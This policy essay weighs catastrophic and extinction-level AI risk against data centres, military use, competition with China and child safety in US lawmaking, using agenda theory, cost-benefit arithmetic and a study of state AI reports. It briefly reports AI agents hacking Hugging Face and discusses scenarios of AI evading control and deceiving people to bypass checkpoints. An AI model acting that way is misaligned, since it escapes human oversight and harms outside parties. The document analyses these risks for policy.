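# Catastrophic AI risk as a policy priority, compared with data centres, military use, competition with China and child safety

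## What it means for an AI risk to be a policy priority

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes mass death or comparable damage through misuse, accident or loss of control. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people cannot stop or reverse. Much of the time legislators spend on AI goes to four other concerns: data centres, military use, competition with China and child safety. Whether catastrophic risk ranks above or below these depends heavily on what one counts.

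Events in Washington in the first week of December 2026 show the difficulty. Senator Bernie Sanders said the country should consider AI development a national emergency, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). He has also proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence). The same week, the House of Representatives passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which speeds up permits for energy and infrastructure projects. The vote was 249 to 176, and the bill went to President Trump. Its AI-related provision makes data centres pay for new electrical generation and transmission, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*.

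In September, too, researchers and executives from AI companies were warning of a threat to humanity. But News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the only action Congress could plausibly take before the midterm elections was a "relatively toothless measure" on consumers' electricity costs. Legislators may not believe the warnings, but they could equally believe them and have no bill they agree on, expect a veto, or find electricity prices easier to legislate about.

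### The risk and its four competitors

Extinction-level risk is the part of catastrophic AI risk in which humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Most law on the subject sets a far lower threshold. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually known as SB 53, covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars in damage. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the conduct covered: expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; crimes or cyberattacks committed without meaningful human intervention; and a model evading its developer's or user's control.

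Fifty people are less than a hundred-millionth of the world's population, so an official can support a law on "catastrophic risk" without holding any opinion about extinction. The superintelligence ban that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 addresses risks much closer to extinction. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the ban's summary includes systems capable enough to dominate humans, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

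Data centres house the servers on which companies train and run AI models, and they use a great deal of electricity and water. Electricity prices in the United States have risen 39% in five years, and public opposition to data centres cuts across party lines, according to WXXI News' *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill amid environmental concerns* (2026).

Military use means armed forces using AI to find targets, guide weapons or plan operations. Part of the dispute is about how much a human must decide before a machine applies force. Another part is the fear of facing an enemy with better systems, which overlaps with concern about competition with China. The New Republic's *AI Execs Are Demanding Government Support* quotes Senator Chuck Schumer's warning in early 2025 that a country behind China on AI would fall behind "economically, militarily, scientifically, educationally, everywhere".

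Competition with China is the effort to keep American AI ahead of Chinese AI. Its main legal tool is export controls, which are government limits on selling foreign buyers advanced chips or access to them. Politicians also cite this competition as a reason not to regulate AI companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson said "We have to maintain our edge over China" when explaining why he would not hurry AI legislation, according to Scripps News' *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*.

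Child safety covers harm to minors from chatbots, AI-made sexual images and online services more generally. Congress has long considered the subject, but a bipartisan bill on children's internet safety has stalled several times. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 called on Congress both to protect children and to hold down electricity costs.

### How a problem reaches the agenda

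The policy agenda is the limited set of problems that officials are seriously working on at a given time. It is limited partly by time. When the warnings about AI peaked in September 2026, the House had three or four working days left before its members went home to campaign (McDaniel, 2026, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI, the House went home early*). McDaniel adds that Congress has not passed its regular spending bills in anything like the normal manner since the 2019 fiscal year. Authority is also limited. After the midterms, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would have cut into their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

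The best-known account of which issues governments act on comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon. He described three streams that run through government more or less independently. In the first, people come to see some condition as a problem that government ought to deal with. In the second, specialists work out proposals and argue over whether they are feasible, often before anyone has a problem to attach them to. The third is politics, which includes elections, the public mood and the balance between parties. Policy changes when the three meet, in what Kingdon called a policy window. The window is brief, and somebody, a "policy entrepreneur", has to join the streams before it closes.

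The account fits September 2026 reasonably well. Many legislators saw a problem, especially after AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face, in the summer. There were also proposals, including a bill to require an off switch for advanced systems and the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers of advanced AI to undergo audits and assessments. But the political conditions for action were missing, as Trump dismissed the warnings, Johnson said that AI legislation could not be rushed, and an election was seven weeks away. The same election gave legislators a reason to act on electricity costs, because voters were complaining about them.

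Policy windows close partly because the public loses interest. In *Up and down with ecology*, Downs (1972) argued that American attention "rarely remains sharply focused upon any one domestic issue for very long", a pattern he called the issue-attention cycle and divided into five stages. In the first, the problem exists but mostly experts know about it. In the second, the public discovers it with alarm and is enthusiastic about solving it. In the third, people realise what significant progress would cost. Interest gradually declines in the fourth. In the fifth, the issue enters what Matthew Cahn, quoting Downs, gives as "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest", though the problem may still be largely unsolved.

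Downs wrote about attention, which could in principle rise and fall without lasting effect. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested the link to government organisation in the United States and found that organisational activity was busiest during the peak of public concern or immediately after it. If action on AI follows the same pattern, a legislature in recess near the peak would miss the period when it is most likely to act.

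Alarm about a problem often starts with a focusing event, a sudden and visible incident that moves the problem up the agenda. As Senator Mark Warner said in the Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing to act* (2026), "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment". The financial collapse of 2008 and the COVID-19 pandemic were such moments, and Congress acted fast in both cases. Extinction-level risk fits this pattern badly because no legislature would be left to respond. Only smaller incidents can serve as focusing events for it, and officials have to agree that an incident such as a hacked company is a sign of something worse.

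### Stated and revealed priority

A stated priority is what officials say matters most in speeches, documents or surveys, while a revealed priority is what they devote votes, money, staff and enforcement to. Commentators often contrast the two to accuse politicians of insincerity. In June 2025, for example, members of the House committee on strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party spoke with some urgency about advanced AI, and Representative Jill Tokuda raised the fear of a "loss of control by any nation-state". The Senate was then completing a huge tax and spending bill. Today Headline's *What the big, beautiful bill means for AI* (2025) argued that people who took powerful AI seriously would not have written that bill.

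That inference is weaker than it looks, because the worried members and the drafters sat in different chambers, and a tax bill is an unlikely place for a policy on loss of control. More generally, a single member can't decide which bills get a vote, so what Congress does largely reflects the priorities of the few people who schedule votes and of the president, who signs or vetoes the result. Representative Don Beyer claimed in September 2026 that several AI safety bills already had enough support to pass, and told the Associated Press, "It's very much a leadership issue". If he was right, the voting record understates how much ordinary members care.

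### Six measures and their weaknesses

Public statements are the easiest evidence of priority to collect, but a count of mentions does not distinguish warnings from denials. Trump's remark that the claim AI will destroy the world is a "hoax" would count as a mention of catastrophic risk. The order in which a politician lists concerns is hardly better evidence. Senator Josh Hawley said in September that Congress needs to protect working people, children online and people threatened by data centres, and also to make sure that frontier models are "not going to blow up the internet and/or the world". He listed catastrophe last, though it is plainly the worst of these harms.

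Survey answers depend heavily on what is asked. A person who calls an outcome terrible may still think it unlikely, remote or someone else's job to prevent. Shortly before the midterms, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reported that polls showed voters were wary of AI but did not rank it high among the issues that decided their votes. In a later exit poll, 56% said that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026). Opinion may have shifted, or the questions may have differed enough to explain the gap. The exit poll also combined AI and data centres in one item, so someone angry about an electricity bill and someone afraid of human extinction would have given the same answer.

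Bills are easy to introduce, and some are publicized before they are introduced. In mid-September 2026, the superintelligence ban had been announced but not yet introduced. A single bill can also have opposing effects on safety. As first introduced, the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict AI development that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It would also make testing and auditing rules uniform across the country, as Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) explains. Those federal rules would preempt, or override, state laws on the same matter, so anyone who thinks the state rules are stronger could count the bill as a loss for safety.

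Votes and enacted laws are stronger evidence, since they need majorities, but they can still mislead badly. The House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act in September by 417 votes to 3, but the bill only required state regulators to consider a standard under which data centres would pay the full cost of the power upgrades they need, according to Boston 25 News' *House passes bill aimed at addressing impact of data centers on energy costs*. Two weeks later it failed in the Senate with 57 of the 60 votes it needed, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senate kills bill that could potentially shield Americans from skyrocketing power bills*. BAAJA is even harder to classify. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, one of its authors, says that it makes data centres pay for their power, while Senator Ed Markey, quoted in Mother Jones' *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill* (2026),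 called it a "greased-up slip n' slide" for permitting them, and both descriptions could be true. A federal tally would also miss the frontier-model laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed.

Spending allows priorities to be compared in a common unit, but a single sum can cover different aims. In 2024 a Senate working group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years, both to develop AI and to put safeguards around it, and little came of the recommendation. Problems also differ in how much they cost to address. A transmission line costs more than a team of model testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, so a ranking by dollars puts physical infrastructure first regardless of which problems officials think matter most.

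Enforcement shows whether anyone applies the rules, but the records are easy to misread. Lau and colleagues report that licensing files released in November 2026 showed the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. Those approvals make the controls look loose, but the files also showed that none of the chips had yet shipped. Enforcement is even harder to judge for catastrophic risk, because the rules aim at events that have not occurred, and an empty record could mean either that the rules worked or that nobody applied them.

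An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose the members of a legislature rate five AI concerns from 0 to 10 by how bad the worst outcome would be, and a clerk then counts two years of bills and laws.

| Concern | Average severity | Bills introduced | Laws passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction-level risk | 9.1 | 12 | 0 |
| Military use | 8.0 | 6 | 2 |
| Competition with China | 7.6 | 20 | 3 |
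| Child safety | 7.2 | 31 | 1 |
| Data centres | 5.4 | 9 | 4 |

Extinction-level risk ranks first by severity, third by bills and last by laws, while data centres go from last by severity to first by laws. These rankings can differ even if every member answered the survey honestly. The survey did not ask about likelihood, and members who put the chance of extinction at one in fifty might rank it fourth if asked what to take up this session. The 31 child-safety bills could be mostly rival drafts of one proposal, and the data-centre clauses became law as part of energy packages that members wanted for other reasons. An issue is neglected if it gets less attention or money than the likely harm, and the chance of reducing it, would justify. The lack of laws on extinction-level risk is consistent with neglect but does not prove it, because the legislature may have examined all twelve bills and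 found that none would help.

### Two claims about crowding out

Crowding out means that attention to one issue reduces attention to another, or action on it. In debates about AI, some people say that catastrophic risk crowds out other issues, and others say that those issues crowd out catastrophic risk.

Those who worry most about extinction say that more familiar issues draw attention away from it. They can point to a week in September when former AI workers gave apocalyptic warnings, but the only AI-related bill scheduled for a vote was the Ratepayer Protection Act, which concerns electricity (Financial Express, *Trump’s ‘next oil’ boom targeted in new US bill*, 2026). This is weak evidence, because the president and the speaker both opposed quick action, and a safety bill would probably not have been scheduled even without the electricity bill.

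Critics of extinction warnings make the opposite charge. They say that talk of a remote disaster draws attention away from people whom AI is harming now, and that it suits companies that would rather discuss future models than present products. A federal law on catastrophic risk could also override state protections against everyday harms if its preemption clause were broad enough. But the FRONTIER Act as introduced would have left states free to regulate harms involving children, employment and discrimination, according to the reporter Rebecca Kern in the Broadband Breakfast preview.

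Testing each claim requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and experiments and records of attention can provide only part of that comparison. Both claims could also be wrong, since concern about one issue may increase concern about another. For example, some lawmakers want a moratorium on data centres until safeguards ensure both that AI is safe and that utility prices do not rise. William Lawrence, elected to the House from Michigan in November, built his campaign on opposition to local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development. The answer may also depend on what is measured, because the public can become more worried about every AI issue at once, but this does not give the House more voting days.

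## The arguments for ranking extinction-level risk high or low

Whether Congress neglects extinction-level risk depends on how high the risk should rank. Some people rank it near the top because so much would be lost. Others rank it low because nobody has shown that it is likely, or because they think losing to China would be worse. Still others refuse to rank it against present AI harms, which they think can make a catastrophe more likely.

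### Scale, irreversibility and who pays

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement signed by AI researchers, executives and other public figures. The signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). The statement gives no probability and proposes no policy. It compares AI only with dangers outside AI, so it doesn't help a legislator decide whether extinction risk should come before child safety. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said in the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that governments should confront a possible threat to human existence while also grappling with immediate risks such as misinformation and malicious use.

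The simplest argument for a high rank is based on expected harm, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. A small chance of losing everyone can outweigh the certainty of a much smaller harm. Many people associate this argument with longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in decisions made now. Shulman and Thornley think that democratic governments cannot use the longtermist version, because it implies cutting existential risk even if that requires extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They also think governments do not need it, because standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that they should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

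A second reason is that nobody can learn from an extinction. Governments usually act after a disaster and correct their rules after the next one. In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, Wiener (2016) describes a class of rare catastrophes for which this method fails. He argues that the inability to learn from them is a better argument for precaution than uncertainty is. Most of the competing issues on the agenda allow for later correction. If a law on data centres fails to hold down electricity prices, for example, voters will see their bills and a later Congress can amend it.

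However, the irreversibility of extinction does not determine how much precaution is justified. Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* that eliminating catastrophes is impossible and that in many cases governments should not try. Their example is a ban on deepwater drilling, which would remove one source of disaster but would often be undesirable. The example applies only partly to extinction, because an oil spill leaves people alive to clean it up. Wiener also warns that precaution against one catastrophe can cause another.

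The case for ranking extinction-level risk high also rests on an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who cause it. A company that builds a dangerous model keeps the profits if all goes well and bears only a tiny part of the loss if everyone dies. No court could make it pay afterwards. Stanford economist Charles Jones has described the decision about whether to slow down as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's sensible choice leaves all of them worse off. As he told Gilson (2026), each AI lab reasons that slowing down would not stop the others, so it might as well stay in the race. National governments have a weaker version of the same problem. About 340 million of the world's eight billion people live in the United States, so an American government that counted only its own residents would leave out about 96% of the lives at stake.

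Extinction risk also has no identifiable group of victims who can yet press for action, as people near a planned data centre or the parents of a child harmed by a chatbot can. *Risk and Regulatory Policy* (Wiener 2010), a set of slides for a conference in Paris, lists several reasons why the public does not press for action on such risks. People cannot recall a previous event, and very large death tolls numb their concern. Officials get no near-term political reward for preventing something unlikely. The usual deterrents also fail because the institutions that would face punishment might not survive.

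People may ignore expert warnings about extinction-level risk. *Cassandra's Curse* (2022) models a group of people who contribute to a shared harm and an expert who gives them advice, which they cannot verify, on how bad it will be. When the group is large, its members ignore the expert and act on what they already believed, presumably because they know the expert has a motive to exaggerate. The model fits voters better than it fits frontier AI companies, of which there are only a few.

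These points explain why governments might neglect a real extinction risk, but they do not show that the risk is real, because an imaginary danger would also have no victims and no constituency.

### The arithmetic

US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. Suppose, for illustration, that a policy lowers the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.9%. In a population of 340 million, that saves 340,000 expected lives (340 million × 0.001), worth $3.4 trillion. If the chance were instead one in ten million and the policy again removed a tenth of it, the policy would save 3.4 expected lives, worth $34 million, which is a hundred thousand times less.

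The result depends just as much on how well the policy works. The table gives the value of the lives saved for three invented probabilities and three invented degrees of success.

| Chance of extinction | Policy removes a tenth of the risk | Policy removes a thousandth | Policy removes a millionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $3.4 trillion | $34 billion | $34 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $34 billion | $340 million | $340,000 |
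| 1 in 10 million | $34 million | $340,000 | $340 |

A policy that slightly reduces a large risk can be worth as much as one that greatly reduces a tiny risk. A hypothetical child safety law that was certain to prevent 500 deaths a year for ten years would save 5,000 lives, worth $50 billion, which is more than every entry in the table except the one at the top left. A senator who believed that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone could therefore still put the child safety law first, if she doubted that any bill on offer would remove more than a thousandth of that risk.

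Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, turned this kind of reasoning into an economic model. He starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, in which the United States gave up nearly 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) in the face of a mortality rate of about 0.3%. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the average American's share of GDP for a whole year (about $85,000). How much to spend also depends on what the money achieves. In slightly simplified form, the model makes the remaining risk δ fall with spending x as follows:

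δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α sets how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% and arrives after ten years. Spending can remove half of it, and one full year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. With no weight given to future generations, optimal spending in Jones's model is 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with other values, drawing the initial risk from between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across these runs, but it was zero in 33.1% of them.

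But these figures are inconsistent. By Jones's calculation, eliminating all the removable risk in the baseline case is worth about 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% a year for ten years would cost 158% of a year's GDP and eliminate only two-thirds of that risk. The model seems to compare ten years of benefits with one year of cost.

Over the full ten years, spending 1% of GDP annually would cost about $8,500 per person and, on the baseline assumptions, eliminate about 7% of the removable risk. With an initial risk of 1%, that reduction is worth about $3,300 per person, well below the cost. With an initial risk of 5%, the lower of two median answers that Jones cites from a survey of AI researchers, it is worth about $16,700, or roughly twice the cost. Counting all ten years therefore weakens the claim, which Jones repeats in the abstract of the published book chapter, that spending at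 least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios.

His more general point still holds, because even an unlikely risk can justify spending a lot of money. But nobody has data on how much spending a year's GDP would change the chance of extinction, and the simulations let that effectiveness vary across nearly its whole possible range. The model also treats policy as government spending. A rule requiring companies to report dangerous incidents costs little, so it could easily be worth adopting even if a programme costing over $310 billion a year is not.

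The calculation also helps assess whether extinction-level risk is neglected, because it estimates how much spending would be justified. Jones told Gilson that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". If he is right, the risk is badly neglected. In a third of his simulations, however, the right amount is zero, so no level of spending would be too low. A concern's rank among AI issues does not determine whether it gets too much or too little spending.

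Low spending is still relevant because, as in the equation above, the first efforts on a problem usually achieve more per dollar than later ones. Doubling a small team of model testers could be worthwhile even if a very large programme would not be.

### Doubts about the probability and the mechanism

Every calculation so far depends on a starting probability. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, say that the available numbers are speculation presented as measurement. They accept that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late, but reply that governments must prioritise and do not worry much about alien invasions, for example. Their objection applies to forecasts of rare or unique events in systems that are not purely physical. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike, which is also rare, by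 counting asteroids and calculating their orbits, but no comparable record exists for the arrival of machines that outthink people.

In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replies that putting beliefs into numbers makes forecasters accountable, because others can track who predicts AI progress accurately. This works for forecasts that can be checked within a few years. But no one would survive to score a correct forecast of extinction, and someone who predicts next year's AI test scores well may be no better than others at predicting extinction.

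A better reply is that unreliable estimates do not justify confidence that the risk is high or that it is low. Any standard that rules out an expert's estimate of a 5% chance of extinction also rules out a sceptic's estimate of 0.001%, and a government that rejects both still has to decide whether to act.

Other sceptics object that nobody has shown how extinction would come about. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, focus on superintelligent systems that act against humanity on their own. They point out that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consumption, or by changing the environment, and that AI currently does none of these. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and it could do without people only if mines, shipping, power plants and chip factories all ran without human labour.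 Each step towards such an economy would give people a chance to see the danger growing and intervene. Richards and colleagues do not call extinction impossible, and they want some research on it to continue, but they think it should not be ranked beside pandemics and nuclear war.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) doubt that the later checkpoints would hold, because a superintelligent system could make money on financial markets and persuade or deceive the people whose help it needed. This reply assumes abilities that no existing system has shown, so anyone who doubts that a superintelligent system will ever exist can reject it. For those who accept the assumption, the early checkpoints matter most, especially the decision whether to build the system at all. But these checkpoints help only if somebody has the authority to stop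 development. The argument may therefore support a modest amount of lawmaking in advance, such as rules on who can halt a training run and on what evidence.

The Hugging Face hack shows that AI agents can do serious damage to an outside company, but it provides little evidence about whether AI systems could survive without people.

Richards and colleagues also argue that known harms should come first because researchers have documented them and proposed remedies. Their examples are facial recognition that governments can use to track people and images of events that never happened. In terms of the table, they doubt that anyone knows how to remove even a thousandth of the extinction risk, whereas work on present harms has visible results. This argument is good where a tested remedy exists, but the remedies they cite are a declaration and a set of recommendations, not laws that have been shown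 to work. Familiar harms don't always lead to laws either, as the stalled bill on children's internet safety shows. Richards and colleagues also believe that concern about extinction crowds out attention to present harms.

A related argument for a lower rank is that the danger from AI comes from people being careless, greedy or too trusting. On this view, governments have reason to correct those failings anyway, so they need no special effort on runaway superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues grant that many serious risks do come from such failings, but reply that someone has to study the extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter most. They add that people might get only one chance to respond correctly, unlike with most technologies.

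### Whether to trust very small probabilities

Philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, thinks sceptics have the burden of proof the wrong way round. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) responds to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday. Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Criminal courts ask more of the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so harmful, and Price thinks wrongly dismissing an extinction risk would be even worse. In his view, those who want to set the risk aside therefore have to show much more than those who want to keep it under review.

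Price uses commercial aviation to suggest a very crude upper limit on the risk that people should accept from AI that threatens the species. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the limit is roughly one in ten million. The comparison is inexact because the aviation figure is for a single flight, while the AI figure would cover a whole technology. More importantly, the limit is far too low to set priorities. At one in ten million, removing the entire risk would be worth about $340 million to the United States, which is enough to justify a research programme but not to make the risk a national priority. Jones's model recommends spending nothing at a risk of 0.1%, which is ten thousand times higher than Price's limit. The two positions are compatible because a risk can deserve continued study even when it is too small to justify heavy spending.

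Wiener wants more attention to rare catastrophes but cautions that the number of scenarios grows as the probability under consideration falls. His list of possible catastrophes includes asteroid collisions, black holes and contamination brought back from outer space. Philosophers call the extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which anyone can demand action by describing a large enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny and that decision-makers should rely on the expertise of those who raise the concern. The first point depends on the probability estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust.

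Very small probabilities deserve particular suspicion when offered as reassurance. Price recounts that before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. Two of the shuttles' 135 missions ended in disaster, so the engineers were much closer.

A tiny risk estimate can be no more reliable than the reasoning behind it. Suppose an analyst puts a risk at one in ten million, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that her analysis is badly wrong and the true figure is 1%. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, a hundred times her estimate.

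The same doubt weakens proposals that rely on tiny probabilities. A bill with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction may also have a tiny chance of hastening it, perhaps by moving research to a less careful country. If neither probability has any basis, multiplying both by eight billion lives does not show which is larger. The bill needs another justification, such as evidence that it would make ordinary accidents less frequent.

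The dispute over AI risk does not depend much on tiny probabilities. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates set out to show that common estimates were too high and still put the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. Bates argued that averages mislead when the uncertainty at each step of a forecast spans several orders of magnitude, and that the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. But the average is what matters for expected harm. If a risk is equally likely to be 10%, 1% or 0.1%, the middle value is 1%, but the average is 3.7%, because the 10% case accounts for most of the expected deaths. Even 1.6% is higher than the 1% Jones started with. Most of the disagreement is therefore between people who accept estimates of about this size and people who think no estimate is good enough to use.

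### Losing to China as the larger danger

A third group worries most that the United States will lose its lead in technology. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body, warned that America's technological predominance, "the backbone of its economic and military power", was under threat (quoted in Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*). People who take this view expect the country with the best AI to have the strongest armed forces and economy, and they do not expect China to stop if the United States slows down. On this view, American caution would leave the danger from AI in place while giving up American influence over it. Some also fear that an authoritarian government with superior AI could watch and control people so thoroughly that nobody could ever remove it. Bucknall and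 Dori-Hacohen accept that some futures of this kind could count as existential catastrophes, so the argument for putting competition with China first is sometimes a claim about which catastrophe is more likely.

The best reply is that the race itself makes catastrophe more likely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point out that fear of falling behind can discourage safety precautions, hinder international agreements and push governments to invest in autonomous weapons. They also cite the AI Now Institute, a research group, which observed that the urgency of beating China rests on an assumption that America would build better values into its AI. Even if it did, those values would be little help if the makers could not control the system.

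An invented example shows where the two sides differ. Suppose the chance of extinction is 2% if both countries race, 1% if both slow down and 1.8% if only the United States does. By slowing down alone, the United States removes a tenth of the risk and loses its lead, while an agreement removes half. Someone who thinks China would never keep an agreement can reasonably prefer to race. Someone who expects China to keep one should want negotiations, and could still support export controls to gain time for them. If Chinese developers are much less careful than American ones, American restraint might instead raise the risk.

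### Refusing to choose

A final group thinks the ranking is a mistake. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen borrow the idea of a risk factor, something that may not destroy humanity itself but makes it more likely that something else will. Their example is a war between great powers, which could lead the countries involved to use nuclear weapons or develop worse ones. They argue that AI is already a risk factor, even without human-level intelligence, because it shifts power between states, companies and citizens and weakens information security. If AI-made falsehoods destroyed trust in health officials, for example, a country might respond disastrously to an engineered pandemic.

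If they are right, some work on present harms also addresses extinction risk. Several measures seem to serve both purposes. Even Richards and colleagues expect general agreement on keeping autonomous AI out of the nuclear chain of command, and they think research on detecting manipulative AI is useful now. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) recommends measures designed for people who think AI is mostly hype, those who think it is a powerful but normal technology and those who expect superintelligence. These include better testing, incident reporting and more technical expertise in government. Price adds that a single approach to near and distant risks would waste fewer resources than separate specialisms.

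The weakness of the risk-factor argument is that it identifies causal paths without measuring how much each one matters, and some may matter very little. Military AI has a fairly direct connection to great-power war, but a law against AI-made sexual images of children and a rule on who pays for a transmission line have almost none. These laws may be well worth passing for other reasons.

Some measures that reduce one risk could also worsen another. Restricting the open release of AI models might keep dangerous systems out of circulation, but Richards and colleagues note that it could also make the industry less transparent and help monopolies. In a milder example from Swoboda and colleagues, removing bias from training data helps with present harms but may do nothing about extinction. Even when measures don't conflict, a legislature with only a few voting days left would have to choose between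 them.

### What evidence could settle

The Federation of American Scientists advises policymakers to ask anyone with a proposal what evidence would change their mind, and whether they expect it to arrive before the chance to act has passed. No direct evidence about the probability of extinction can arrive in time, but evidence about the steps leading up to it can. This would include whether AI systems keep to the limits their operators set, how long they can work without help, how much AI research they can do themselves and how quickly people notice when something goes wrong. The case for ranking extinction risk high would weaken if systems became much more capable and still failed only in ways people easily caught, but sceptics would have less reason to rely on checkpoints if systems hid what they were doing and operators found out by accident.

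Researchers can more easily investigate whether policy can reduce the risk. They can compare what companies do before and after a reporting law takes effect, and check whether government testers find dangers that the companies missed. Such studies would help show which column of the table a bill belongs in. They would matter even to someone who won't estimate the probability of extinction, because a rule that developers ignore is a poor use of time however high or low that probability is.

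The argument about China depends on how closely Chinese developers follow American ones, how careful they are, and whether both governments keep small agreements that each can verify. The risk-factor argument needs estimates of how much a present harm adds to a later danger, which could start with studies of whether false information has worsened responses to past emergencies.

Some of the disagreement is about values, and evidence can't resolve it. When Jones added future people equal in number to the present population, and valued each life at twice the remaining life of an average American today, his baseline recommendation rose from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. The accounting problem affects both figures, but the direction of the change is sound. Two officials who agreed on every probability could still rank extinction risk differently if one gave more weight to future people or to people in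 other countries.

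## What official documents and speeches put first

Legislators and governors rarely estimate the chance of extinction, but they do commission reports on AI. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) looked for committees that American state legislatures or governors had set up to examine AI, and compared the risks in the committees' reports with those that researchers write about.

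### Eighteen state reports

For each state, the researchers searched Google for up to 64 phrases, such as "Virginia state legislature AI committee", and checked the first ten results. They found committees in 31 states, 18 of which had published a report. The reports run from 5 to 100 pages, and most date from 2023 and 2024.

The researchers then coded the reports, sorting passages into categories and counting them. They counted only explicit statements of risk, so a warning that personal data might leak qualified, but a sentence calling data privacy important did not. Even a single brief mention of a risk counted. One researcher matched each risk to the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that sorts more than 700 risks from 65 documents into 24 categories. The table gives some of the results.

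| Risk | Share of state reports | Share of repository documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 61% | 63% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 50% | 17% |
| Lack of transparency | 50% | 33% |
| Environmental harm | 16% | 38% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 57% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 11% | 25% |
| Competitive dynamics | 5% | 19% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 0% | 48% |

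None of the 18 reports mentions the last category, which is the closest to loss of control. For cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, the paper gives 13% in its text but 16% in its table. The table is probably right, because three of 18 reports is 16.7%, while 13% would be 2.3 reports.

The comparison with the literature is lopsided, as Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge. They chose the repository because its documents classify AI risks. People who write such classifications try to include every risk, and may give a rogue AI one line among dozens. The 48% therefore does not mean that half of all researchers think the risk is important. A committee that advises a state government also has no reason to cover as many risks.

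Comparing risks within the state reports avoids this problem. Eleven of the 18 reports mention unfair discrimination and nine mention unequal performance, but none mentions AI with its own goals. The committees' instructions probably explain part of the gap. Connecticut's working group had to advise on the ethical use of AI by state government, Wisconsin's task force dealt with the workforce, and South Dakota's committee also covered children's access to the internet. Several committees recommended keeping a human in charge of AI decisions, which is relevant to controlling AI, but they meant it as a safeguard for everyday uses in government and other sensitive sectors.

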